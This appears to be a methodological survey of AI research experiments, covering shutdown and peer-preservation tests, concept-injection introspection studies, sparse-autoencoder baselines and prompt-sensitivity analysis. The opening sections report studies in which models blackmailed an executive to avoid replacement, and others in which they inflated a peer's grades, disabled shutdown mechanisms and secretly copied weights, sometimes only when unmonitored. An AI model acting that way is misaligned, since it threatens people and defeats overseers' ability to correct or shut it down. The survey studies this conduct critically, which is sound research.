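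The results of an experiment by Anthropic are harder to explain by a conflict with the task. Models acting as a company's email assistant discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many threatened to expose him. Most of the models tested still blackmailed him when Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same priorities. In their reasoning, the models sometimes referred directly to self-preservation, but sometimes they argued that their removal would harm the company or doubted what they had been told about the replacement. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

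### Protecting another model

Later work tested how much such behaviour depends on prompts that push a model towards its goal. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 in which scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. A summary by Elstner, apparently of the same work, reports baseline scheming rates close to zero in four realistic settings, except for a rate of 3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one of them. Prompt passages written to encourage agency and pursuit of goals could produce high rates, but passages taken from real products rarely did.

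*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, seems to point the other way. It reports that models will act to save a different model from shutdown without being told to. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned task.

In these experiments, a model working for a fictional company called OpenBrain must grade another model or manage the files that hold the other model's weights. If it does this job faithfully, the other model, its "peer", will be shut down. Models inflated the scores of failing peers, changed settings to disable the shutdown, and copied the peer's weights to another server. Some protected the peer only when they did not expect monitoring. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had previously worked well with the peer.

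The drive to finish a task cannot easily explain why a model would protect its peer. In Palisade's test, sabotage helped the model do what the user had asked. Here it interfered with the task, because the user had asked for honest grades or for files to be deleted. A model reasoning only about how to complete its assigned task should let its peer be shut down.

But a prompt can encourage a behaviour without stressing a goal. The models read details of their past dealings with the peer that have no obvious use in the assigned job, and a model might reasonably treat these as a hint about what the story requires. Gerson and Aditya warn about such implicit nudges in general. Protection was much stronger for friendly peers than for hostile ones, which suggests that the background story mattered a good deal. However, all seven models in the original version of the study gave some protection even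 to peers they had clashed with, so the story did not account for everything. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied a peer's weights when the researchers ran the scenario in two tools that companies use to build agents, which made the software more realistic but not the story.

The behaviours also differ in how worrying they are. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly to do work that would shut down a peer, called it unethical and asked for an appeals process. Refusing openly overrides the user's request, but the user knows about it and can give the job to someone else. Secretly copying weights is much worse, so a single "peer preservation" rate covering both would be hard to interpret.

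The same study found that a peer's presence made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials on average with a peer present, compared with 1 percent without one. The condition without a peer provides a useful control, but adding a peer also gives the model a relationship to reason about. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes reasoned that its own shutdown would leave the peer without a partner.

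Song's team does not know what causes this behaviour. Its suggestions include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, a concept of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a real preference for preservation. Telling the models explicitly that the peer's shutdown takes precedence would test whether clear instructions work here as they did for Gemini in the maths test. Replacing the peer with a human employee who faces dismissal would help distinguish concern for other AI systems from a general reluctance to harm a colleague. Song told Kahn that her team had not yet tried that replacement.

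## Yes-or-no questions and claims of model introspection

Claims that language models can introspect, meaning that they can accurately report their own internal states, rely heavily on yes-or-no questions. Anything that disturbs a model may change its answer to such a question, so the form of the question can matter, just as the wording of an instruction can change what a model does in shutdown tests. Researchers anticipated this possible artefact from the start, and later tests have only partly confirmed it.

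Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with *concept injection*. A model's description of its own thoughts proves little by itself, since its training data are full of people describing theirs. Concept injection puts a known state inside the model, so that the experimenter can compare the description with it:

1. For a word such as "bread", record the activations at one layer when the model reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is the concept's vector.
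2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials.
3. Add the vector to the activations, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model stayed coherent, reported an injected thought before using the word for the concept, and named the right concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

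Lindsey recognized that the injected vectors might simply make the model more likely to answer "yes", or less certain in all its answers. As a control, he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise.

### How a disturbance can turn "no" into "yes"

Godet (2025) was not convinced by this control in *Introspection or confusion?*. He injected a vector for capital letters into a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and several smaller models. The models sometimes answered "yes" when he asked whether they detected an injected thought, but they also sometimes did so when he asked, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

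Godet then measured the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". As he varied the layer and strength of the injection, this difference changed in much the same way for both questions. At one intermediate strength, the model answered "yes" to the introspection question and "no" to the arithmetic one. Someone who looked only at the answers could have mistaken this for introspection.

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and d is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Suppose an injection adds 3 to d on every question. If d starts at −2, the probability of "yes" rises from 12 to 73 percent, so the more likely answer changes from "no" to "yes". If d starts at −10, the same injection raises the probability from 0.005 to only 0.09 percent, and the model still almost always answers "no".

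Lindsey's control could have missed such an effect, because he reported answers, not logits. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent, which corresponds to a d of about −3.5. Adding 2.1 to d would raise that rate to 20 percent. The same increase on a factual question with a starting d of −10 would produce a "yes" about 4 times in 10,000.

A push towards "yes" would not explain how Claude named the right concept. The vector could explain this, because Lindsey kept it in place while the model answered, which makes words related to the concept more likely. The objection therefore depends on two effects, one to explain the "yes" and another to explain the name.

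### A correlation of 0.999

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) repeated Godet's comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with 40 combinations of injection layer and strength. They measured how far each injection moved the logit difference on a detection question and on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed on average by 0.006 logits, which is indistinguishable from zero.

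Hahami and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from this correlation in different parts of the paper. In the abstract and main text, they say it shows that the yes-or-no question is confounded in small models. In an appendix, they say a correlation of 0.999 confirms that the model's "yes" answers reflect sensitivity to the injection and not a general bias.

The near-perfect correlation supports the opposite of the appendix's conclusion. It means that the model's answers to the question about injected thoughts and to the factual questions changed together. If the model were responding specifically to the question about injected thoughts, only its answer to that question should have changed.

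The correlation doesn't establish the bias by itself either, because it ignores the size of the shifts. Shifts of 10, 20 and 30 on the detection question would correlate perfectly with shifts of 1, 2 and 3 on the control, even though the detection question would be more sensitive. The stronger evidence for bias is that the two shifts were almost equal at every setting. The appendix describes a different control question and different settings, and gives an average of −0.006 for the control alone. Even if that figure is right, readers can't compare it with the average for the detection question, which the appendix doesn't give.

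The result comes from one fairly small model. Hahami and colleagues point out that Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers in Claude, and suggest that the problem may not arise in larger models.

### A task without "yes" or "no"

A bias that affects every answer can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, or hide one it has. In *Introspection via localization* (December 2025), Godet used a task in which the bias could not help the model. He showed models five sentences, injected a vector into the activations for one sentence, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. He wrote the start of the answer himself, up to "It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply a number.

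Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Models with more than about 1 billion parameters did better, and accuracy generally rose with size. Gemma 3 27B reached 98 percent at its best layer, though based on only 50 predictions. Godet wrote that he had not expected the experiment to work in such small models and that it had changed his mind considerably.

Hahami and colleagues got similar results. At its best setting, Llama-3.1-8B found the right sentence about 88 percent of the time, even though its yes-or-no answers had shown no sign of detection. The yes-or-no question had therefore missed information that the model could use. The best setting was not typical, however. In a version with ten sentences, the model averaged 16.8 percent across all settings, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

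A model may not need introspection to find the injected sentence. When Godet asked the model which sentence it preferred, it chose the injected one only as often as expected by chance, so the vector did not simply make the model choose that sentence regardless of the question. But a commenter found that asking for the most abstract sentence worked at least as well as asking about an injected thought. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made the sentence seem more abstract. A model could then pick it because it stood out, without distinguishing a change in its activations from a change in the text.

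### What a control question has to match

To show that an injection affects a detection question in particular, researchers need a control question that the injection would affect equally if it had no specific effect on detection. The control question should have a similar probability of "yes" before the injection, cover a similar topic in similar words, and produce about as much uncertainty in the model's answer.

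*Introspection or entropy?* (2026) shows why the starting probability matters. The study injected 50 concepts into 14 open-weight models. Confident "no" answers tended to move towards "yes", but confident "yes" answers, such as to whether the Earth is round, tended to move towards "no". The injection therefore seems to weaken whichever answer was more likely beforehand, so the term "yes-bias" is not quite accurate. Averaged over all the models, the detection question moved no further than the factual controls, but individual models showed differences of up to about 4 logits between the two, some in each direction.

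Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a wider range of controls on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation and removed the vector before asking about it. With a plain prompt, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes". When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. The largest shifts for each kind of question were:

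| Question | Usual probability of "yes" | Largest shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Was a concept injected? | 0.8% with the document | 39.1 |
| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | About 0% | Under 0.2 |
| Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen? | About 100% | Under 0.2 |
| Does pineapple belong on pizza? | About 50% | 8.0 |
| Do snakes have eyelids? | Unreliable | 25.8 |

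Each factual question in the table stands for a group of 4 to 16 similar ones.

The obvious factual questions are weak controls because their probabilities of "yes" start so close to 0 or 100 percent. The pizza group is more informative. The rise from 0.8 to 39.9 percent corresponds to about 4.4 logits, and adding that much to a question with even odds would raise its probability of "yes" to about 99 percent. The pizza group shifted by at most 8 percentage points, which rules out an equal logit increase on every question.

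The results don't fit an injection that weakens every answer by the same factor either. To produce the same rise, the injection would have to shrink the logit difference between "yes" and "no" to less than a tenth of its original value. A question with a one-in-a-million probability of "yes" would then rise to more than 20 percent, but the probabilities for the obvious questions hardly changed. These are rough calculations from averages, but they make a single bias common to all questions unlikely.

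Questions that people often get wrong, such as the snake question, are more troubling. They shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they shifted more than the introspection question did. They are the closest match to the introspection question in uncertainty, but there were only four of them and none was about the model itself. The gap between 39.1 and 25.8 points is therefore fairly weak evidence that the effect is specific to introspection.

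*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested controls that matched the topic and wording more closely, using two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On 20 ordinary questions that called for a "no", injection produced little sign of a general yes-bias. In the models' intermediate layers, injection mostly left the balance between "yes" and "no" unchanged or moved it towards "no". This answers part of Godet's objection, because a hidden push towards "yes" should have been visible in those layers.

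They then kept the framing of the injection experiment but asked about things that could not be true. In 29 percent of coherent trials at one of the settings that worked best for detection, Qwen answered that it had hands it could feel. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it answered yes in 16.3 percent. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly. The experiment's framing and the injection together therefore create some bias, even though injection has little effect on ordinary questions.

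Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either false claim, so the closer controls explain only part of the effect at that setting. At many other layers, these controls may explain nearly all of it. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether a different model in a transcript had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence either way, but its rate of yes answers often matched the rate for questions about itself.

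Lederman and Mahowald at first took the layers where Qwen answered "yes" more often about itself than about another model as evidence that it had direct access to its own states. But the question about the other model used a much longer prompt. When they put the question about Qwen in a similarly long prompt, it also answered "yes" less often. Using a shorter question about another model reduced the gap but often did not close it. They still think the models can introspect, but they are less confident that the gap shows direct access.

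### Detecting a change and naming it

The evidence that a model can detect a change is better than the evidence that it can identify the injected concept. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9 percent of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts it named, 74.8 percent were "apple", whereas a model with access to the injected concept should at least make mistakes related to it.

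Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection just before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. This suggests that the model had named many concepts correctly because the vector made those words more likely as it wrote.

*Introspection or entropy?* tested whether models could identify an injected concept, using a closely matched control. The experimenter asked about one concept, such as oceans, and injected either that concept or an unrelated one. The question was worded identically in both cases, so the starting probability of "yes", the topic and the uncertainty all matched. None of the 14 models shifted significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept was the one in the question than when it was unrelated.

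Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. When they gave their model a list of nine concepts, its intermediate activations often favoured the right one, even though the injected vector was no longer present. With the best prompt, the model's choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. It almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". A member of the team objected to *Introspection or entropy?* because that study left the vector in place while the model answered, which adds noise. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist and affect the model's choice without the model recognising them as an injected thought.

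Detection is harder to reproduce in some experiments than in others. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no successes in 400 trials by Lindsey's strict criteria. It tested only two concepts, on a compressed version of the model, and injected them at layers 70 to 100. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Llama's detection rate was highest at layer 30 and lowest at layer 70, so the choice of layer may explain much of the failure.

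*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 27B that Lindsey also worked on, gives another reason to doubt that detection is only a push towards "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. In 23.3 percent of pairs, the model reported an injected thought both times. If detection depended on one direction that promoted "yes", reversing the vector should have pushed the model towards "no". The researchers also found that detection and identification relied on largely separate mechanisms.

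Researchers still dispute whether the models detect a change in their own activations or just something odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. Three open-weight models could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a separate process that monitors the model's other computations, and that answers to questions alone cannot establish that such a process exists. Lederman and Mahowald accept a weaker standard. They compare the models to people who correctly sense that something has affected their thinking and then make up an explanation of what it was.

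## Experiments that separate the hypothesis from the incidental choices

Lederman and Mahowald asked a model whether it could feel its hands, keeping everything in the injection experiment except the ability it was meant to detect. Most of the experiments that exposed problems in the earlier cases were about as simple. They reflect seven habits, most of which the original researchers could have applied before publishing, often with the same network and data.

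| Habit | Procedure | Case it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component believed harmless | Retrain without it and compare the scores | The residual connection that added a hidden term to the toy network's labels |
| Cross the suspected factor with the hypothesised one | Test every combination, including unnatural ones | Prompt layout in evaluation-awareness probes, and the advice format in emergent misalignment |
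| Recode the targets | Train the same probe on another description of the same facts | "Black" and "white" as labels for Othello squares |
| Rescale quantities that should not matter | Multiply by a constant and check that the result stays the same | The large logits behind defensive distillation |
| Test outside the range of the training and test data | Add inputs from other sources and with other correct answers | BERT neurons read from one corpus, and GPT-4's list of primes |
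| Run the method where no structure exists | Use a random network, a random direction or a question whose true answer is "no" | "Yes" answers about injected thoughts |
| Vary the wording and report the spread | Repeat the test with several phrasings and give the full range | Unclear priorities in the shutdown tests |

### Carrying out the tests

A researcher who calls a component harmless is predicting that the result will survive without it. To test this, she has to retrain the network without the component. Deleting it from a finished network proves little, because the other parts learned to work with it. Removing the residual connection from the trained toy network, for example, would have raised the loss whether or not the neurons were computing in superposition.

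Crossing two factors means building combinations that rarely occur, such as a user's message laid out as an exam question. Whoever writes these prompts also adds their own style. In Devbunova's experiment, DeepSeek wrote only one of the four sets of prompts. One remedy is to have the same model rewrite all four sets, including those that already have the right layout, so that they share its style. A similar control would help in experiments on emergent misalignment, where rewriting medical advice as different medical advice would show how much the rewriting alone reduces the effect.

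New labels should carry the same information as the old ones, as "mine" and "yours" do for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Otherwise the score may improve only because the task got easier. Reporting how many labellings the researchers tried also helps.

Rescaling is one invariance test, and shuffling multiple-choice answers is another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating activation space at random. This points each neuron's axis in a random direction but keeps all distances and angles, so a linear probe trained on the rotated activations should do as well as before. A finding that survives the rotation is therefore about the space as a whole, not particular neurons. The comparison in BERT, where random directions looked meaningful about as often as neurons did, was a version of this test.

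Inputs from outside the original range are useful when the hypothesis and the most mundane alternative explanation predict different results for them. For GPT-4, those inputs were composite numbers, and a few dozen would have been enough.

### Random networks as a null baseline

Null baselines take the most care, because a researcher can remove structure in many ways. Chance performance is usually too weak a baseline, because even a random network's activations depend on its input text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several nulls for different questions. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered at all, while reinitialising a single block tests whether that block mattered.

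Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders this way. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones
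- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding

They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated that feature.

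At 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and randomised models' scores overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. At the smallest sizes, the randomised models scored lower than the trained one.

One possible reason is that text is sparse to begin with. Suppose an input is a sum of a few features out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z is mostly zeros. A layer of random weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z unchanged, so an autoencoder may still be able to find the features. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

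A common reply is that random networks have much simpler features. Many respond to a single token, such as "file", and these are the easiest to label because "activates on this word" predicts their activations almost perfectly. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features and could make little sense of the rest. A trained network also has features that a random one should lack, such as those that track position in the text.

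Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens with the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not show the same rise.

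The reply explains the result, but the score is still not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Entropy can't replace the score, because the noise version had consistently high entropy even though its features meant nothing. The two measures are more useful together, since a feature that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate label is harder to get from a random network. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

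The results also depended on the choice of null model. On some measures, the re-randomised models resembled the trained models more than the untrained ones did, probably because re-randomising preserved the size of the trained weights. Someone who compared the trained models only with the untrained ones might have attributed this larger difference to learning.

### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted what the autoencoder could learn, rather than replacing the language model with a random network. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. The researchers froze the decoder at random directions, froze the encoder at random weights, or "soft-froze" the decoder by keeping each direction's cosine similarity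 to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. They trained the remaining parts as usual.

These baselines reportedly score about as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing here tests whether a single feature can identify a concept. Causal editing tests whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it assigns to Parisians.

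These figures sound as though one random autoencoder did as well as a trained one at everything, but the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. For one design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three seeds were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
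| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal-editing score needs its own null baseline. It averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is not much better than that, and only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained one.

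Soft-freezing also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a new direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a component of only about 0.02 along any given direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of aligning with an arbitrary real feature. That seems right, but a component of 0.6 may be enough to edit a fact. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a component of at most 0.31, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.681. This supports their argument, although 0.31 is still about 15 times the typical component of a random direction.

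"Match" also slightly overstates the result. Across three layers in two language models, trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But some of the headline gaps are too small to mean much. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the noise in such scores by scoring one fixed autoencoder five times, also at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Two single scores had to differ by 0.016 on interpretability, or 0.035 on sparse probing with one feature, to be reliably different. The probing gap of 0.03 is below the probing threshold. The interpretability gap, also 0.03, is above the interpretability threshold, though Korznikov and colleagues used a somewhat different scoring method. The 0.01 gap in causal editing is much smaller than the standard deviation across training seeds, which was about 0.05.

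A separate experiment used artificial activations, so the researchers knew the true features. These were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each autoencoder could learn exactly 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining 67 percent of the variance.

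Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. It is less clear how far the recovery rates apply to language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another and real features are not. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to real activations, where its partly random versions again performed nearly as well as the trained one.

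### Tests that random baselines fail

Trained autoencoders do much better than random baselines on some tests where researchers know what there is to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Karvonen and colleagues on a network trained on chess games. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from the trained network's activations and 0.01 from a random network's activations.

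Even that test needed a further check, because autoencoders still scored 0.52 at layer 1, where probes found little information about the board. The score was high because many pieces were on their starting squares, and leaving those pieces out reduced it to 0.01. The survey also cites an experiment in which autoencoders with frozen random decoders were much worse than trained ones at controlling which name GPT-2 used to complete a sentence.

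When nobody knows the true features, researchers can check whether the same ones appear again with a different random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can get high label scores, but their features do not reappear across seeds. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies a stricter test to a vision model by checking whether the effect of ablating a feature carries over to its closest match in an autoencoder trained from another seed. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. This control shows that passing depends on the match, but it can't show that passing depends on the directions the autoencoders learned, because both conditions used trained autoencoders.

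Researchers can randomise the targets instead of the network. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues predicted properties of everyday concepts from BERT's word embeddings, then repeated this with shuffled properties. They write that the shuffled properties reached nearly the same scores, but in their table the scores on one dataset are 0.10 for shuffled properties and 0.25 for real ones. They may have been comparing each score with its ceiling. Predicting the real properties from themselves scored only 0.27, and predicting the shuffled ones from themselves scored 0.13, so both results were fairly close to the best possible. Reporting the ceiling alongside a null baseline makes the baseline easier to interpret.

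Another of their tests looks more damaging, because replacing each concept's correct category with a random one lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. But the dataset has 2,526 properties, and if categories are a small share of them, even a perfect method's score would fall only slightly.

### Rewording prompts and judges

A researcher can remove a residual connection to test its effect, but a question always has some wording, so she can only try several wordings and report how much the result varies.

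In a five-day project in 2026, participants in an AI safety training course varied the prompts used in alignment evaluations. They took seven prompts from tests of honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 kinds of variation, from typos and formatting to changes of tone. Fourteen models then answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation 4 times.

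The participants found no clear sign that deeper changes had larger effects or that more capable models were steadier, though they had expected both. The only consistent effect was that models became more sycophantic when a question was presented as hypothetical, with the largest increases in less capable models. In the sycophancy test, almost all models varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. This was less clear in the other two tests.

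The study was too small to settle much. The judges scored honesty and persuasion as yes or no, so with four repeats, one different score changes a rate by 25 percentage points. Repeating each original prompt 20 times was still a good idea, because it shows how much the results vary by chance, which can be compared with the effect of wording.

The wording of the judge's instructions is also a design choice. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 judge prompts in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. The judge assessed an answer either claim by claim or as a whole, with or without an expert persona, and each of these four combinations had three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied all 12 prompts to the same answers, which six models had given to 400 potentially harmful requests, producing 28,812 judgments.

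The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. Averaged over the six models, rewording with the same structure and persona moved the rate by up to 10.8 points, while changing the structure or the persona moved it by about 2 to 3.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the importance of wording, since 10.8 is a gap between extremes and the other figures are gaps between averages. But wording still mattered most when DeepSeek's rates are averaged in the same way, with a gap of 17 points between the highest and lowest sets of wordings, compared with 7 for structure and 2 for persona. Zhang had no human ratings, so the experiment can't show which wording is most accurate.

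The ranking of the models was more stable than their rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places depending on the wording. A single judge prompt would therefore be enough to identify the worst of these models, but not to reliably order the ones in the middle.

Claims about the direction of an effect can also hold when the exact rates change. In *SyPS* (2026), a study of sycophancy, asking a model to judge independently lowered the sycophancy score by 0.196 with the original wording and by an average of 0.182 with paraphrases. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* varied the cutoff score for counting an answer as misaligned from 50 to 90, which changed the misalignment rates but not the overall trends from before to after fine-tuning.

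Paraphrases need checking before use. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026), a study of how researchers score 3D scenes generated from text, found that about half of its paraphrases had drifted in meaning. A spread in results across such paraphrases reflects changes in meaning as well as wording. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) proposes that safety studies publish at least the exact prompt template, the text-generation settings, the policy on question order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their results.

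### The cost of testing combinations

If an experiment has k incidental choices with two settings each, changing them one at a time takes k + 1 runs, one for the original and one for each change. Testing every combination takes 2ᵏ runs. For seven choices, that is 8 runs or 128. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours on one GPU, so 8 would take about 4 days on that GPU and 128 would take about 64 days.

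Changing one choice at a time misses *interactions*, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose there are four choices, A to D, and the score is 40 if A and B both change and 10 otherwise. A researcher who runs the baseline and then changes each choice separately gets 10 in all five runs and concludes that none of the choices matters. Something similar happened with models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, which seemed almost harmless until the system prompt included a request for a Python string.

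A *fractional factorial design* tests a carefully chosen part of the combinations. With four choices, 8 of the 16 are enough to find this interaction. Write −1 for the original setting and +1 for the changed one, list every combination of A, B and C, and set D to A × B × C:

| Run | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 10 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 10 |
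| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 40 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 10 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 10 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 10 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 40 |

The four runs in which A was changed average 25 and the other four average 10, so A has an average effect of 15. B also has an average effect of 15. For C and D, both averages are 17.5, so the effect is zero. This narrows the search to A and B.

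Using fewer runs makes some interactions harder to tell apart. Because D = A × B × C, the product A × B equals C × D in every run, so the averages alone can't distinguish an interaction between A and B from one between C and D. Here, runs 1 and 4 distinguish them, because C and D have their original settings in both. With noisier results, a researcher would need extra runs.

Fractional designs also need fewer runs than changing one choice at a time to reach the same precision. Each effect above compares the average of four runs with the average of four others. Changing one choice at a time would take 20 runs to match that precision, four for each of the five conditions. For seven choices, a standard fractional design needs 16 runs, or 8 days of training in the autoencoder example, and still keeps average effects separate from interactions between pairs.

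Interactions between choices are common enough to justify the extra work. In Zhang's data, judging answers as a whole instead of claim by claim raised DeepSeek V3's harmful rate by 12 points with the first set of wordings but by only 3 with the third. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) crosses language models, prompts, the items to be scored and the evidence for them, and measures how far the models' scores are from the intended real-world impact. The choice of model or prompt had little reliable effect by itself, and most of the error came from interactions.

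Researchers can vary some choices without training a new model. Asking the questions in another format, or rescoring saved answers, takes a small fraction of the compute that training does. It therefore makes sense to use a fractional design for the training choices and test every combination of these evaluation choices on each trained model.

### Which confounds to test first

No set of ablations can rule out every possible confound, because a critic can always suggest another beyond layout, length, source and punctuation. But some confounds are much more likely than others to have produced a given result.

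Which alternative explanation to test first depends on whether the method succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, the most urgent alternative is the simplest way to succeed without the claimed cause. Researchers can often build that shortcut and score it, as with a program that looks only at a number's last digit or a predictor of Othello boards that ignores flips. A shortcut that gets most of the original score is worth testing against the hypothesis in an experiment. If the method failed, as when an attack finds no adversarial examples or a linear probe fails to recover the board, the most likely alternatives are whatever could have stopped it from working, such as vanishing gradients or an awkward choice of labels.

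Choices that differ between the groups being compared should be tested next. Prompt layout differed between tests and ordinary conversations, so it could separate them even if evaluation awareness played no part. A choice that is the same in both groups can't create a difference between them by itself, although it can limit how widely the result applies.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, such as variation between random seeds, from a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. More runs reduce only estimation error, so it makes sense to look for a mismatch before running more seeds. The order of checks can also depend on how long each one takes. Rescaling logits takes minutes, so it is worth doing early even if it probably won't reveal anything.

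Sampling several wordings of a prompt works better than trying to list every possible one. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tests five models on harmful requests, each written in five forms with the same intent. On average, a single form revealed about 53 percent of the unsafe cases revealed by all five together, and about three forms revealed 85 percent. The benefit of adding forms therefore fell quickly, though a very different sixth form might have revealed many new cases.

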